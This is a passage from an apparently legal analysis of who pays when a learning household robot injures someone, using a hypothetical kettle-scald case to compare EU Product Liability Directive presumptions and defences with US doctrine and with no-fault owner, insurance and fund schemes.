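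The maker would say that nothing malfunctioned, because the sensors, motors and software all worked and the network produced an ordinary output for its input. On this view, a malfunction is a departure from how the product works, as when a motor jams. The maker might add that the recital justifies the presumption on the ground that making claimants prove an undisputed defect is pointless, and that the maker disputes this one.

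The Swedish bar association wanted to limit the presumption to undisputed malfunctions for that reason. The Swedish government refused, because a defendant could then avoid the presumption just by disputing the malfunction. It accepted, however, that "obvious" sets a high standard of proof.

The better test is what the robot was supposed to do. Its function was to carry a kettle across a room, and it failed at that if it tipped the kettle onto a child who was standing still, however smoothly it moved. An onlooker could see this without an engineer's help. If the child ran into the arm, or the robot braked for a sudden obstacle and the water slopped out, the malfunction would no longer be obvious and the claimant would have to prove the case another way. Video will often show which of these happened.

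This reading would disadvantage makers, since the presumption would then cover many injuries that fall within the robot's safety budget. Makers could still rebut it, but they would have to persuade the court that a robot which does this once in a million hours is as safe as the public is entitled to expect. The Directive leaves open whether to judge the act or the system, and the presumption would shift the burden of winning that dispute from the claimant to the maker.

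#### Typical damage

Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect. If the kettle robot's defect is that it moves hot liquids too fast near people, a scald is highly typical damage. Courts judge what is typical mainly from similar cases, so the first few claims against a new type of robot will benefit least from the presumption.

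Swedish insurers doubted that a claimant could use the presumption of causation when the defect itself was only presumed, since Article 10 refers to a defect that "has been established". The Swedish government found nothing in the wording to prevent this but left the final decision to the Court of Justice. If the two presumptions cannot be combined, a claimant who relies on an obvious malfunction would have to prove causation in the ordinary way, though in most malfunction cases the cause is clear from the accident itself.

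#### Excessive difficulty

The last presumption is the one most clearly written with AI in mind. A court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that each thing to be presumed is likely. The recitals of the European Union's Directive give machine learning as an example of complex technology, and a causal link that can't be proved without explaining "the inner workings of an AI system" as an example of a complex link. The claimant has to argue that the difficulty exists but doesn't have to prove it or explain how the system's features cause it.

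The text refers to difficulties that remain "despite the disclosure of evidence", but according to the Swedish draft, discussions with the Commission made clear that a claimant can use the presumption without first asking for disclosure. If the maker has disclosed its logs and nobody can explain them, that supports the claim that proof is difficult.

The Svea Court of Appeal in Stockholm thought this rule was closer to a lower standard of proof than to a presumption. That seems right, because the claimant still has to present evidence of the disputed fact, only less of it. An unexplained scald may not by itself make a defect likely, but a scald together with a rise in spill reports after an update probably does.

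### Finland, Sweden and the word "excessive"

Faegre Drinker noticed in June that the Finnish and Swedish drafts had dropped the word "excessive", which might let claimants rely on ordinary difficulty. Lanphear and colleagues wondered whether the omission was lawful, because the Directive generally forbids countries from adopting stricter or more lenient rules.

After business groups complained, Sweden narrowed the rule in its August draft to cases where a claimant can prove the point "not at all or only with particular difficulty". The government sent its bill to parliament on 15 October, and the responsible committee backed it on 19 November (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Parliament was due to vote on 25 November. The committee's version would take effect on 1 January 2027, about three weeks after the Directive's deadline.

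Finland began with a justice ministry working group, whose proposals are in *Tuotevastuutyöryhmän mietintö* (Päivärinne and Kaipomäki, 2026). Finland still had only a draft in September.

The wording will probably matter less for robots than for simpler products, because a claim about a learned policy is already close to the standard example of excessive difficulty. It could matter for a claim that depends on something a competent engineer could find out at moderate cost, such as whether a wrist joint was worn.

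### American discovery and inferences

An American claimant gets far more evidence than Article 9 provides. In federal court, each side can demand any unprivileged material that is relevant to the case and proportionate to its needs. It can also question the other side's engineers under oath before trial and demand documents from companies that nobody has sued. A claimant would normally obtain a safety budget or an email rejecting a slower policy this way. Judges protect trade secrets with confidentiality orders. Gathering this evidence can easily cost more than $60,000 in a case about a trained network, so a lawyer might turn down the child's claim unless other victims join it or punitive damages are realistic.

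Federal courts are stricter with claimants when electronic evidence has been lost. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side if a party should have kept the data in anticipation of a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it and cannot replace it. The court can tell the jury to assume that the data was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of the data. A maker that carelessly lets its robots overwrite their logs every three days would usually avoid that instruction. Some state courts are tougher on parties that lose evidence.

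American law has no list of presumptions like Article 10, but juries can infer negligence from the accident itself under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). The doctrine comes from *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), an English case that American courts adopted, in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. He couldn't show what the warehouse staff had done wrong, and the court held that he didn't need to, because barrels do not fall out of windows if people take care.

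The safety budget weakens that inference for a robot. The maker can use its statistics to argue that about 50 people get hurt every year even when everyone is careful, so an injury doesn't suggest carelessness. The claimant would have to show that this type of accident is different, for instance that careful makers' robots pinch fingers but do not pour kettles over children who are standing still.

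Product liability has a similar rule. Under section 3 of the Restatement (Third), a jury may infer that a product was defective if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not caused solely by something else. The claimant doesn't have to identify the defect or propose a safer design, so this is the nearest American equivalent of the obvious-malfunction presumption, but it is weaker because the jury may reject the inference.

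In 2013 a federal judge let a jury hear a claim over a Toyota Camry that had crashed into a school building in Georgia, although the claimant's experts couldn't identify the software bug they blamed for its acceleration. Many judges expect the claimant to rule out other explanations, which is harder for a household robot because the owner's instruction, a remote operator or an update after sale might have caused the harm.

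### The AI Liability Directive that never passed

Article 10 applies only to product-liability claims, so it does not help someone who claims that the owner or a remote operator was careless. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to fill that gap. Its recitals, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)496* (2022), also cover harm that product liability leaves out, such as discrimination. The Commission feared that victims of AI would face high initial costs and longer lawsuits than other victims, and that many would give up.

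The proposal would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presume carelessness if a defendant refused. Courts could also have presumed that a defendant's carelessness caused what the AI system did. For that, the claimant would have had to prove the carelessness, and show that it had probably influenced the system's output and that the output caused the damage. Unlike the 2024 Directive, the proposal would not have made anyone liable without fault.

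For household robots, the second tool would have been useful against companies but of limited use against families. It would have applied to someone using AI privately only if that person had materially interfered with the system's operation, or had failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to. Telling a robot to hurry might count as interference, though a court could also see it as ordinary use.

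In February 2025, the Commission announced in its work programme for the year that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. National governments had been lukewarm, and industry groups argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules already covered most cases. The Trump administration was attacking European technology rules at the time, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, denied that American pressure was the reason. The objection about overlap is fair for a claim against the robot's maker, but it fails for a claim against an owner or a remote operator, where the child can rely only on national law.

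### The kettle case with full logs and with none

Suppose first that all the evidence survives. The video shows the child standing still. The robot's software registered the child 1.5 seconds before the water fell, and the arm did not speed up after the owner said "hurry". No remote operator was connected. In simulation, the current policy causes 30 scalds in 1,000 runs and the previous one causes 2.

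The claim against the owner is then nearly hopeless, because the instruction changed nothing. The claim against the maker is strong in Europe, where the child can rely on an obvious malfunction and has good direct evidence. In Texas, the previous version of the policy serves as the alternative design. The maker can still argue that a fleet within its budget is legally safe enough. Different footage, such as the child running into the arm from behind a door, could just as easily have saved the maker.

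Now suppose that the robot overwrote its recordings after three days and the family's lawyer wrote on the tenth day. By then the hosts had returned the robot, and the maker had wiped it for the next customer. The only remaining evidence is the hospital record and the memories of two adults, one of whom is the owner and has an interest in blaming the robot.

In Europe the child would probably rely on excessive difficulty. The fleet's records still exist, although this robot's are gone. At one spill per thousand hours, the fleet should have had about 1,500 spills in the 11 days after the update. If owners reported 3,000, the new version is likely defective, and the adults' accounts make it likely that the defect caused the scald. The maker may try to rebut this by arguing that the child ran into the robot, but it has deleted the footage that could have shown that.

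In an American federal court, the lost recordings would hurt the child's case more. The family would have to show that the maker expected a lawsuit when the data disappeared and that it meant to destroy the evidence. The first is hard to show if nobody had told the maker about the injury. Without that proof, the child needs the jury to infer a defect from the accident, and the maker's lawyer will suggest that the child ran or that the owner is hiding something they did. The fleet's spill records would still help if the family can afford the discovery to get them.

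## Answering the manufacturer's defences: updates, later learning, unknown risks and user fault

Even if the child in the kettle case shows that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the scald, the maker can avoid paying by proving one of the exemptions in Article 11 of the European Union's 2024 Directive. Lawmakers wrote most of these exemptions in 1985, long before household goods received software updates. The maker has the burden of proof at this stage, so missing logs weaken its case rather than the child's.

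### "The defect came later"

Under Article 11(1)(c), a company is not liable if the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. This protects the maker of a robot that was not defective when sold but whose owner later dropped it down the stairs and bent a camera. But under Article 11(2), the exemption does not apply if the defect comes from something within the manufacturer's control: a related service, software or its updates, a lack of updates needed for safety, or a substantial modification.

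The withdrawal applies to every company the child can sue, not just the maker. An importer that brought the robot into Portugal in 2027 could be liable for an update that the maker sent out in 2031 and the importer never saw. A careful importer would want a contract that requires the maker to cover such claims.

How much the exemption helps the kettle maker depends on what happened to the update.

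If the owner installed an update from the maker that made the robot swing round faster with a full kettle, the maker cannot rely on the exemption for defects that arose after sale. The maker could run the original version in simulation to show that the robot was safe when sold, but the same test would show that the update introduced the defect.

The maker is in a better position if the owner refused the update. Suppose a new kind of glass kettle appears after the robot's release, the network mistakes a full one for an empty one, and the owner declines the update that fixes this. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a maker should not be liable for a missing safety update if the owner failed to install it. The child's lawyer could reply that the outcome was arguably still within the maker's control, because it could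 have blocked the robot from carrying kettles until the owner installed the update. A court could also find that a kitchen robot should have coped with unfamiliar kettles from the start. The defect would then have existed at release, and the owner's refusal would not help the maker.

If the maker never issued the update, Article 11(2) again removes the exemption. The Article covers any update needed to maintain safety, so the maker would gain little by pointing out that the recitals discuss missing updates mainly in connection with cybersecurity. The recitals also disclaim any duty to provide updates, but a company without that duty can still have to pay for the harm that follows from not providing one.

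A maker could try to escape liability by shutting down its update servers, since the ability to send updates is part of what keeps a product within its control. A company that abandoned its customers could then face less liability than one that was slow to fix problems. Courts will probably resist that result, but the legal text doesn't clearly prevent it.

In the United States, the claimant normally has to prove that the defect existed when the maker sold or distributed the product. The maker could argue that it sold a safe robot and that the update was a free service. The child's lawyer would reply that the maker distributed the new software as part of the robot, and would add a negligence claim over the update in case the court disagreed.

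### "The robot learned it in your home"

Some household robots may adapt to a particular home between updates. The manufacturer could then argue that the robot learned the dangerous behaviour in that home.

That defence fails if the maker designed the robot to learn by itself, even though the other 49,999 robots never learned the same behaviour. The recitals treat machine-learning algorithms within the maker's control like updates, so the maker remains liable for defects that develop through them. The recital on unexpected behaviour supports the same result.

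Liability is less clear-cut when the owner teaches the robot. Suppose the owner guides the robot's arm along a quicker route to the table, and the robot carries kettles along that route at the height of a child's head. The maker would blame the lesson, but the maker supplied the teaching feature, and clumsy lessons are foreseeable. A sensible design would check each taught movement against fixed limits, such as a maximum speed for hot liquids.

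The maker has a stronger defence if the owner removed those limits with software from an unrelated website, because that change was outside the maker's control. The owner still does not become a manufacturer, because Article 8 applies to someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it or puts it into service, and the definitions restrict both of those acts to commercial activity.

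A business that buys used robots, retrains them to serve tea and rents them to families becomes a manufacturer. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the robot its modification did not affect. This is fairly easy for a company that fitted new hands to a robot whose battery later caught fire, but much harder after retraining, which may have changed any of the robot's movements. If a retrained robot scalds a child, the best evidence would be a simulation of the accident with both the original and retrained versions. If the original version also scalds the child, the original maker is probably liable too.

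Ordinary repairers are safe from claims under the Directive, because the recitals exclude work that does not substantially modify the product.

### "Nobody could have known"

The development-risk defence protects a company that proves nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The law lecturer Guillem Izquierdo Grau, in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, traces the defence to thalidomide, which German doctors prescribed for nausea in pregnancy and which caused malformations in about 4,000 babies. A 1976 proposal would have made manufacturers liable even for undetectable defects. Governments disagreed, and the 1985 directive included the defence but let each country remove it.

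Courts judge the unknown-risk defence against the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, whether or not the manufacturer had it. A published paper showing that robots misjudge glass kettles would probably defeat the defence even if nobody at the company had read it, but a rival's unpublished fleet data probably would not.

Under the old rules, only knowledge at the time of release mattered. Article 11 of the 2024 Directive adds the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control, which for the kettle robot lasts until the accident. The Article joins the two periods with "or", so a manufacturer might argue that ignorance at release is enough, but the recital on this defence mentions only the period of control. Izquierdo Grau, writing about the draft, concluded that a manufacturer cannot use the defence while it controls the product. That goes too far, since the Article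 expressly allows the defence for that period.

#### Knowing the rate but not the scene

The manufacturer in the kettle example expected injuries, including scalds, but did not know that a particular arrangement of child, chair and light would make the arm swing round. The defence depends on whether knowing the general risk counts as knowing about the defect.

The strongest authority against the maker is the Queen's Bench Division's *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), an English case under the 1985 directive. The claimants were 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions or blood products. Doctors knew that about one bag in a hundred carried the virus, but for much of the period they could not tell which. The judge held that a producer loses the unknown-risks defence once it knows, or should know, of the general problem, even if it cannot detect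 it in a particular product. A producer might use the defence for the first cases of an unknown problem, but after that it must accept responsibility for the injuries, for example through insurance.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice also rejected the defence in its 1995 case about an exploding mineral-water bottle, whose hairline crack had escaped seven inspections. On this approach, the kettle maker's safety budget is close to a written admission that the maker knew of the risk.

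An Amsterdam court reached the opposite result in 1999. A patient had received HIV-infected blood during heart surgery from a donor whose infection was too recent for a test to detect, according to the British Institute of International and Comparative Law's case summary, *Rb. Amsterdam 3 February 1999, NJ 1999, 621 (HIV-contaminated blood)*. The supplier put the chance of such an infection at one in a million. The court found the blood defective because the public was entitled to expect blood free of HIV, but it rejected the claim because the development-risk defence applied. A robot maker could similarly argue that knowing some failures will occur does not mean it could have found the one that did. Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas, quoted by Izquierdo Grau, expect the defence to be especially important for learning algorithms in automated vehicles.

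The English answer seems better for robots, because engineers can simulate thousands of kitchens, whereas no test could have detected the virus in the Amsterdam donor's blood. If a simulation after the accident produces 30 scalds in 1,000 runs, the same simulation would have produced them before the update was released. The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time, not on whether the maker looked. The Dutch answer is more persuasive if the failure needs a combination of circumstances so rare that no practical amount of testing would have found it.

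Izquierdo Grau also sides against the manufacturer, arguing that unpredictability is a risk everyone knows AI products carry. He also thinks fleet-wide data leave little room for unpredictable decisions. This argument is weaker, because such data predict the rate of mistakes much better than they predict the next mistake.

None of these rulings binds other EU courts, and the Court of Justice does not appear to have settled the point. The English judge also held that a producer being unable to avoid a risk is irrelevant to whether the product is defective. *The Hepatitis C case*, a note on the judgment by the law firm CMS, calls this conclusion questionable.

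#### Countries without the defence, and the American rules

Finland will keep its long-standing exclusion of the development-risk defence, according to Lanphear and colleagues. An injured child in Finland would therefore win even if no one could have discovered the defect. Hungary limits the defence for medicines, and Germany excludes it for genetically engineered products.

Under Article 18, other countries can still remove the defence for specific categories of product, which could include household robots. The measure must be proportionate and serve a public interest such as public safety. The government must notify the European Commission and wait up to six months for its opinion before adopting it.

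American lawyers use "state of the art" for two arguments, one of which is that nobody knew about the danger. Under the Restatement (Third), a design claim covers only foreseeable risks, so an unknowable danger does not make a design defective. New Jersey's Supreme Court was stricter in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), where it held asbestos companies liable for failing to warn of dangers they said nobody could have discovered. Two years later, it confined the ruling to its facts.

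A maker may also argue that no safer design was feasible. In Arizona, a maker has a complete defence to a design claim if its design matched the state of the art when it first sold the product. The maker in the kettle example would struggle with this argument, because a policy that slows the robot near people already existed.

### "We followed the law"

Compliance with the law is a defence in the EU only if it caused the defect, so the exact wording of the legal requirement matters. If a regulation required every household robot to brake at full force when it detects a person, and that stop threw the water, the maker would have a good defence. If the regulation only required the robot to stop safely, the maker would be liable for its choice of how hard to brake. A maker that follows a voluntary standard, such as one from ISO, is also liable for that choice, because it was free to meet the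 law's requirements in another way.

American courts generally accept compliance with a safety regulation as evidence that a product was safe, but not as conclusive proof. Some states give compliance more weight. In Texas, a maker that met a mandatory federal standard covering the risk is presumed not liable. The claimant can rebut the presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the maker withheld information from the regulator.

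Federal pre-emption is a more powerful defence because it can end a state-law claim however dangerous the product was. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver argued that her 1987 car should have had an airbag. The Supreme Court held that her claim conflicted with federal law because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose between airbags and other restraints. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court allowed a similar claim about a missing shoulder belt because giving manufacturers a choice was not an important aim of the federal belt rule.

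Pre-emption is a weak defence for the maker of the kettle robot. No federal safety standard appears to cover how household robots move, so a state court ruling would not contradict one. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, complying with a federal consumer safety rule also does not remove liability under state law. Congress could bar state liability claims in a future AI statute.

### "The user was at fault"

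Article 13 lets a court reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the harm. If the hurried robot had scalded the owner instead of the child, and a court found the owner 25% at fault, the award would fall from $60,000 to $45,000. One example in the recitals is an injured person who carelessly failed to install an update that would have prevented the accident. An owner who declined the glass-kettle fix could therefore lose part of a claim for a burn, but that refusal would not reduce the claim of a guest burned by the same robot.

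The reduction also covers the fault of anyone for whom the injured person is responsible. A father burned because his daughter ran into the robot might receive less. But a six-year-old is not responsible for her parents, so it seems their inattention should not reduce her compensation.

National law determines whether a young child can be at fault. German law does not treat children under seven as at fault, but France's highest civil court accepted in 1984 that a five-year-old had contributed to her own accident.

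A third party's act does not reduce the injured person's claim. To protect consumers, the recitals apply this rule even when the third party is a hacker. If a hacker uses a security flaw to steer the robot into somebody, and the flaw made the robot defective, the maker owes full compensation and is left to recover the money from the hacker.

#### Where jurors put the machine's share of the blame

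When American jurors divide fault, they cannot assign a share to the robot, because a robot cannot be a party. Jurors who blame the robot therefore have to assign its share to someone else.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, tested how people reassign an AI system's share of the fault, using 199 American participants recruited online. Each judged two of four invented cases about generative AI: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business files. None of the cases involved a robot. Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that the system could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

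About 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one case. In 71 of the 97 judgments that blamed it (73%), some of the AI's share moved to the victim, the user or both when the AI was removed. Much of that shift is rescaling, because removing one party and keeping the others in proportion raises each remaining party's percentage. Shifts beyond rescaling occurred in 26 of 95 judgments (27%).

Even rescaling can cost an injured person money where each defendant pays only its own share. Suppose the jury in the kettle case wants to put 45% of the fault on the maker, 40% on the owner and 15% on the robot. If the maker takes over the robot's share, it pays 60% of the $60,000, or $36,000. If the jury rescales instead, the maker's share is about 53%, or $31,800. The child then has to collect the $4,200 difference from the owner, who may not have it. In the EU the maker owes the whole $60,000 either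 way.

In the final round, the researchers taught some participants a threshold rule, such as one that gives nothing to a victim who is at least 50% at fault. Only 10 of 258 judgments (3.9%) moved across the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among participants who had not learned such a rule. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could safely make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly liable, so that a victim could collect full damages from either.

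The shift of blame would probably be smaller in a product-liability claim over a robot, because the claim is about a defect in the maker's own product. The study gives little support to the worry that a humanoid with a name might seem more like a culprit than a chatbot does, since participants who saw more of a mind in everyday AI systems were at most slightly more likely to blame the AI. As in Viscusi's experiments, participants decided alone.

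### Time limits

Under Article 16, the child has three years to sue. The period starts when the family knows, or should know, about the injury, the defect and the company that could be liable. If the robot uses a learned policy, the family may not discover the defect until someone reports a rise in spills, so the period can start long after the scald. National rules that pause the period still apply, and some countries, including France, pause it for children.

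Under Article 17, a claim also expires 10 years after the particular robot reached the market, unless the injured person has already started proceedings against a company that could be liable. The limit is 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. The longer limit will rarely matter for scalds, but it could for a lung disease caused by fumes from a robot's battery. American limits vary by state. Texas generally bars product claims 15 years after the sale, and some states have no equivalent limit.

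A substantial modification starts a new 10-year period, while ordinary updates do not. If a laundry robot reaches the market in March 2027, claims over it would normally expire in March 2037. If the maker teaches it to carry kettles in March 2031, and the first risk assessment had not foreseen this, the new period runs until March 2041. According to the recitals, an AI system's continued learning can also amount to a substantial modification, though it may be impossible to tell on which day that happened. A maker could avoid the restart by listing every chore it might add in its first risk assessment, but a claimant's lawyer could then use that list to show that the maker had foreseen the danger.

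## Compensating without fault or defect: owner liability, compulsory insurance and funds

Suppose the kettle robot had slowed down as it should have, and the six-year-old had run out from behind a door into its arm. The logs survive, the instruction to hurry made no difference, and no available control policy would have prevented the spill. The child has the same burn and the same $60,000 loss. But nobody was careless and the robot was not defective, so the child recovers nothing under negligence or product liability.

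Some legal systems already compensate victims of other kinds of accident without requiring fault or a defect, and reformers have proposed similar schemes for robots. The schemes differ mainly in who pays.

### Making the owner liable

Under German law, someone who keeps a dog as a pet is strictly liable if it knocks over a visitor, however well the owner trained it. The usual justification is that animals act on their own and nobody can fully predict them, and the same can fairly be said of a learned policy.

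Similarly, the keeper of a car in Germany must pay for injuries it causes, without proof of carelessness, unless the cause was an outside event such as a natural disaster. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Haftung bei Unfällen mit Elektrokleinstfahrzeugen im Straßenverkehr* (2026), the government's e-scooter bill, defines the keeper as the person who uses the vehicle on their own account and has the control that such use requires, even if someone else owns it. Because car insurance is compulsory, the injured person can claim directly from the insurer.

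Vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h were exempt from the rule, and the bill ends the exemption for e-scooters. The Bundestag adopted the bill unchanged on 9 July 2026, according to the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Haftung bei Unfällen mit Elektrokleinstfahrzeugen im Straßenverkehr* (2026). The Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, let it pass on 25 September, and it takes effect on the first day of the quarter after its official publication (Hesse, *Bundesrat beschließt neue Haftungsregeln für E-Scooter*, 2026). That will probably be 1 January 2027.

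Scooter claims give a rough idea of how much harm it takes to prompt such a law. In 2023, insurers settled about 5,000 third-party claims on 990,000 insured scooters, or roughly five per 1,000. The kettle fleet injures about one person per 1,000 robots a year, though the scooter claims probably include property damage as well as injuries.

The bill's main reasons apply only partly to robots. One was that people injured by rented scooters often could not find out who had been riding, but someone injured by a household robot would usually know whose home it happened in. The government also argued, with rental companies in mind, that whoever profits from an activity should bear its risks. A household robot benefits both the family, which saves time, and the maker, which collects the rent. But a family that leases a robot for months would probably be its keeper under the German definition, so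 the rule would make the family liable and not the company that trained the robot.

The bill leaves motorised wheelchairs exempt because they let disabled people take part in social life and cause few accidents. There is a good case for also exempting a robot that carries drinks for someone whose hands tremble.

French law goes further because it covers things in general. Under Article 1242 of the Civil Code, a person is liable for harm caused by things in their keeping, and proving that they took care is no defence. In *Franck* (1941), a thief killed a pedestrian with a stolen car. France's highest civil court held that the car's owner was no longer its keeper because he had lost its use, direction and control. A family that tells a robot what to carry has its use and arguably its direction, but whether it has control is less clear when the maker can change the robot's behaviour overnight.

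French courts have sometimes divided the keeping of a thing between two parties. In 1956, after some oxygen cylinders exploded, the Cour de cassation accepted that a carrier might be liable for how a thing is handled but not for its internal structure, which could remain in the manufacturer's keeping. A robot's neural network looks like internal structure, but a court would probably not use this distinction against a manufacturer now, because the EU's product liability rules govern claims based on a defect.

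The best argument for owner liability is that it is simple. An injured guest has an obvious defendant and needs no expert evidence about the robot's neural network. The family also chose to bring the robot into the house. However, they can do little to make it safer beyond keeping it away from hazards such as kettles. The rule also does little for the people who live with the robot and face most of the risk, since an injured owner can't claim compensation from themselves.

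### The European Parliament's operator rule

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, with compulsory insurance. Operators could not have avoided liability by showing that they had taken care or that the system had acted autonomously. Compensation would have been capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some other losses. Only systems on an official list would have counted as high-risk, and an early draft of the list included autonomous robots.

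The proposal distinguished two kinds of operator. The frontend operator benefits from the system and has some control over its risk, while the backend operator continuously defines its features and supplies data and support. In the kettle case, the host family would probably be the frontend operator and the maker the backend operator. But a backend operator that was also the manufacturer would have stayed under the product liability directive. The maker would therefore have paid only if the robot was defective, leaving the family and its insurer to pay for residual harm.

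Parliament cannot introduce EU legislation itself, and in 2022 the Commission proposed the weaker AI Liability Directive instead. The proposal left strict liability and compulsory insurance to a review five years after the rules took effect, and that review was dropped when the Commission withdrew the proposal. The Commission's expert group on liability had already been cautious about homes in 2019, when it recommended strict liability for new technologies that can cause significant harm and gave those used in "non-private environments" as its example.

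That distinction makes sense for a thermostat but less so for a humanoid robot that weighs as much as a ten-year-old and handles boiling water. Like a pedestrian who encounters a delivery robot, a guest in someone's kitchen has hardly agreed to the robot's presence.

### Charging the maker for every injury

The American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed a scheme for automated vehicles, called manufacturer enterprise responsibility, in the *Virginia Law Review* in 2019. Manufacturers would all contribute to a fund that paid for every bodily injury arising out of the operation of a highly automated vehicle, without anyone having to prove a defect. The scheme would begin once such vehicles made up a quarter of those on the road, and it would largely replace lawsuits over these injuries. Abraham and Rabin thought that disputes about whether an algorithm was defective would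 become expensive and rather artificial once there was no human driver to blame.

The same rule would compensate the child in the kettle case without any argument about doors or slower policies, and it would also cover the family that lives with the robot. It would cost the robot's maker $60 a year per robot, about 1% of a year's rent at NEO's price of $499 a month.

The usual objection to making manufacturers pay for injuries without fault or defect is that it turns them into insurers of their customers, as it would for makers of kitchen knives. It isn't obvious why a robot maker should pay when a child trips over a robot parked at its charger. But unlike a knife, a robot can move on its own, so a sensible rule could cover injuries from the robot's own movements and exclude those where it was merely an obstacle. Courts would still have to decide hard cases, such as a toddler who pulls on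 the arm of a robot holding a pan, though American workers' compensation has handled similar questions for a century.

Making manufacturers liable simply because their product caused harm would probably need a new EU law, because the 2024 Directive generally forbids stricter national rules. The Directive allows national liability on grounds other than a defect, but liability for merely causing harm may be too close to the Directive's own subject. The Court of Justice took a narrow view of such national rules in *González Sánchez* (2002).

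### The insurer pays first

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer of an automated vehicle liable when the vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The injured person must show that the vehicle at least partly caused the accident, but need not show carelessness or a defect. An insured person hurt in their own car can also claim, which ordinary motor liability cover does not allow.

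After paying, the insurer can recover the money from anyone who would have been liable to the injured person, such as the car's maker. The insurer may refuse to pay an insured owner who knowingly skipped a safety-critical software update. It must still pay an innocent third party, but can then claim the money back from the owner.

Applied to robots, this would spare the child the hardest part of the case. The family's insurer would pay the $60,000 and then decide whether to bring a claim against the maker over the network. The insurer would also be better placed to win that claim. If it covered a fifth of the robots in the kettle example, it would handle about ten injuries a year and could notice that several followed the same update, which no single family could do.

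The insurer still has to prove a defect to recover anything. If the child ran into a robot that was working properly, the insurer bears the loss and spreads it over its customers' premiums. Owners therefore pay for residual harm under insurance-first schemes, as they do under keeper liability, but these schemes compensate victims far more reliably.

Such a scheme needs compulsory cover to work. This would be harder to enforce than car insurance, which relies on number plates and police checks, because nobody inspects homes for uninsured robots. The simplest fix would be to require the manufacturer to include insurance in the sale or lease, and to have the robot switched off if the cover lapses.

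### Public and industry funds

New Zealand has covered accidental injuries without regard to fault since 1974. The Accident Compensation Corporation, a public body, pays for treatment and rehabilitation and replaces 80% of an injured worker's lost earnings. It would cover the scalded child even if the child were visiting from abroad. In return, injured people generally can't sue for compensation, although they can still seek exemplary (punitive) damages. Levies on employers, workers and vehicle owners fund much of the scheme, but taxpayers cover people who don't earn, including children. The scalded child would therefore get treatment but no damages for pain, and the maker of the kettle robot would pay nothing towards the claim.

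A general accident scheme compensates more people and spends less on lawyers. The main objection is that the cost no longer falls on the company that could prevent the next accident.

The American vaccine programme charges the industry instead. Congress created it in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. A tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents finances a trust fund. Claimants don't have to prove that the vaccine caused their injury if the programme's table lists the injury and it appeared within the time the table sets. The programme caps awards for pain and suffering at $250,000. An injured person has to go through the programme before suing a manufacturer, and the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that the law bars all claims over a vaccine's design.

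Vaccines, like other medicines, resemble learned robots in that their harm can be predicted only as a rate. A table of compensable injuries for robots might include a scald that happened while a robot was carrying hot liquid within two metres of the injured person. A levy of 6 cents per operating hour would cover the kettle fleet's injuries, but not the cost of running the fund. The public interest in protecting makers from lawsuits is much weaker for laundry robots than for vaccines, because society wants nearly everyone vaccinated. A flat levy would also charge careful and careless makers the same rate.

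Article 8(5) of the 2024 Directive lets member states use or create schemes, preferably without public money, to compensate people harmed by defective products. The schemes apply when no company is liable under the Directive, or when the liable ones are insolvent or have ceased to exist. They could help a family whose robot maker went bankrupt, which is quite likely in a market full of start-ups. They would not compensate a child scalded by a robot that was as safe as the public could expect, because that robot is not defective.

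### Partial immunity for makers of open robots

In *Open Robotics* (2011), the law professor Ryan Calo took the opposite approach and proposed shielding makers of open robots from liability for what users do with them. An open robot can run anyone's software and take new parts, as a personal computer can. Calo thought this openness had made computers so useful, and he worried that manufacturers who feared lawsuits over their customers' actions would sell only closed robots with fixed functions. His models were American laws that protect gun makers when someone commits a crime with their product, and websites when users post something harmful.

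The immunity would be narrower than it sounds. If an owner downloaded a kettle-carrying skill from a stranger and the robot scalded a guest while using it, the maker would not be liable. The 2024 Directive already reaches a similar result for software that a maker merely allows. In the kettle case itself, the maker's own policy moved the arm, so the maker would remain liable for any defect.

Immunity mainly disadvantages the injured guest, who is left with a claim against a hobbyist or the owner. It would be easier to justify if owners of open robots had to carry insurance. The case for immunity also depends on a prediction about the market that has not obviously come true, since companies now sell household robots with downloadable skills and software kits without immunity.

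### Chinese law and the insurance on sale

Under China's Civil Code, people generally pay for harm they cause through fault, while producers and sellers are liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. Animal keepers are strictly liable unless the victim acted deliberately or with gross negligence. The Code has no article on robots. An older statute let courts split a loss between two blameless parties as fairness required, but since 2021 Article 1186 has allowed this only where another law provides for it. A child in China would probably get no compensation either in the no-defect version of the kettle case.

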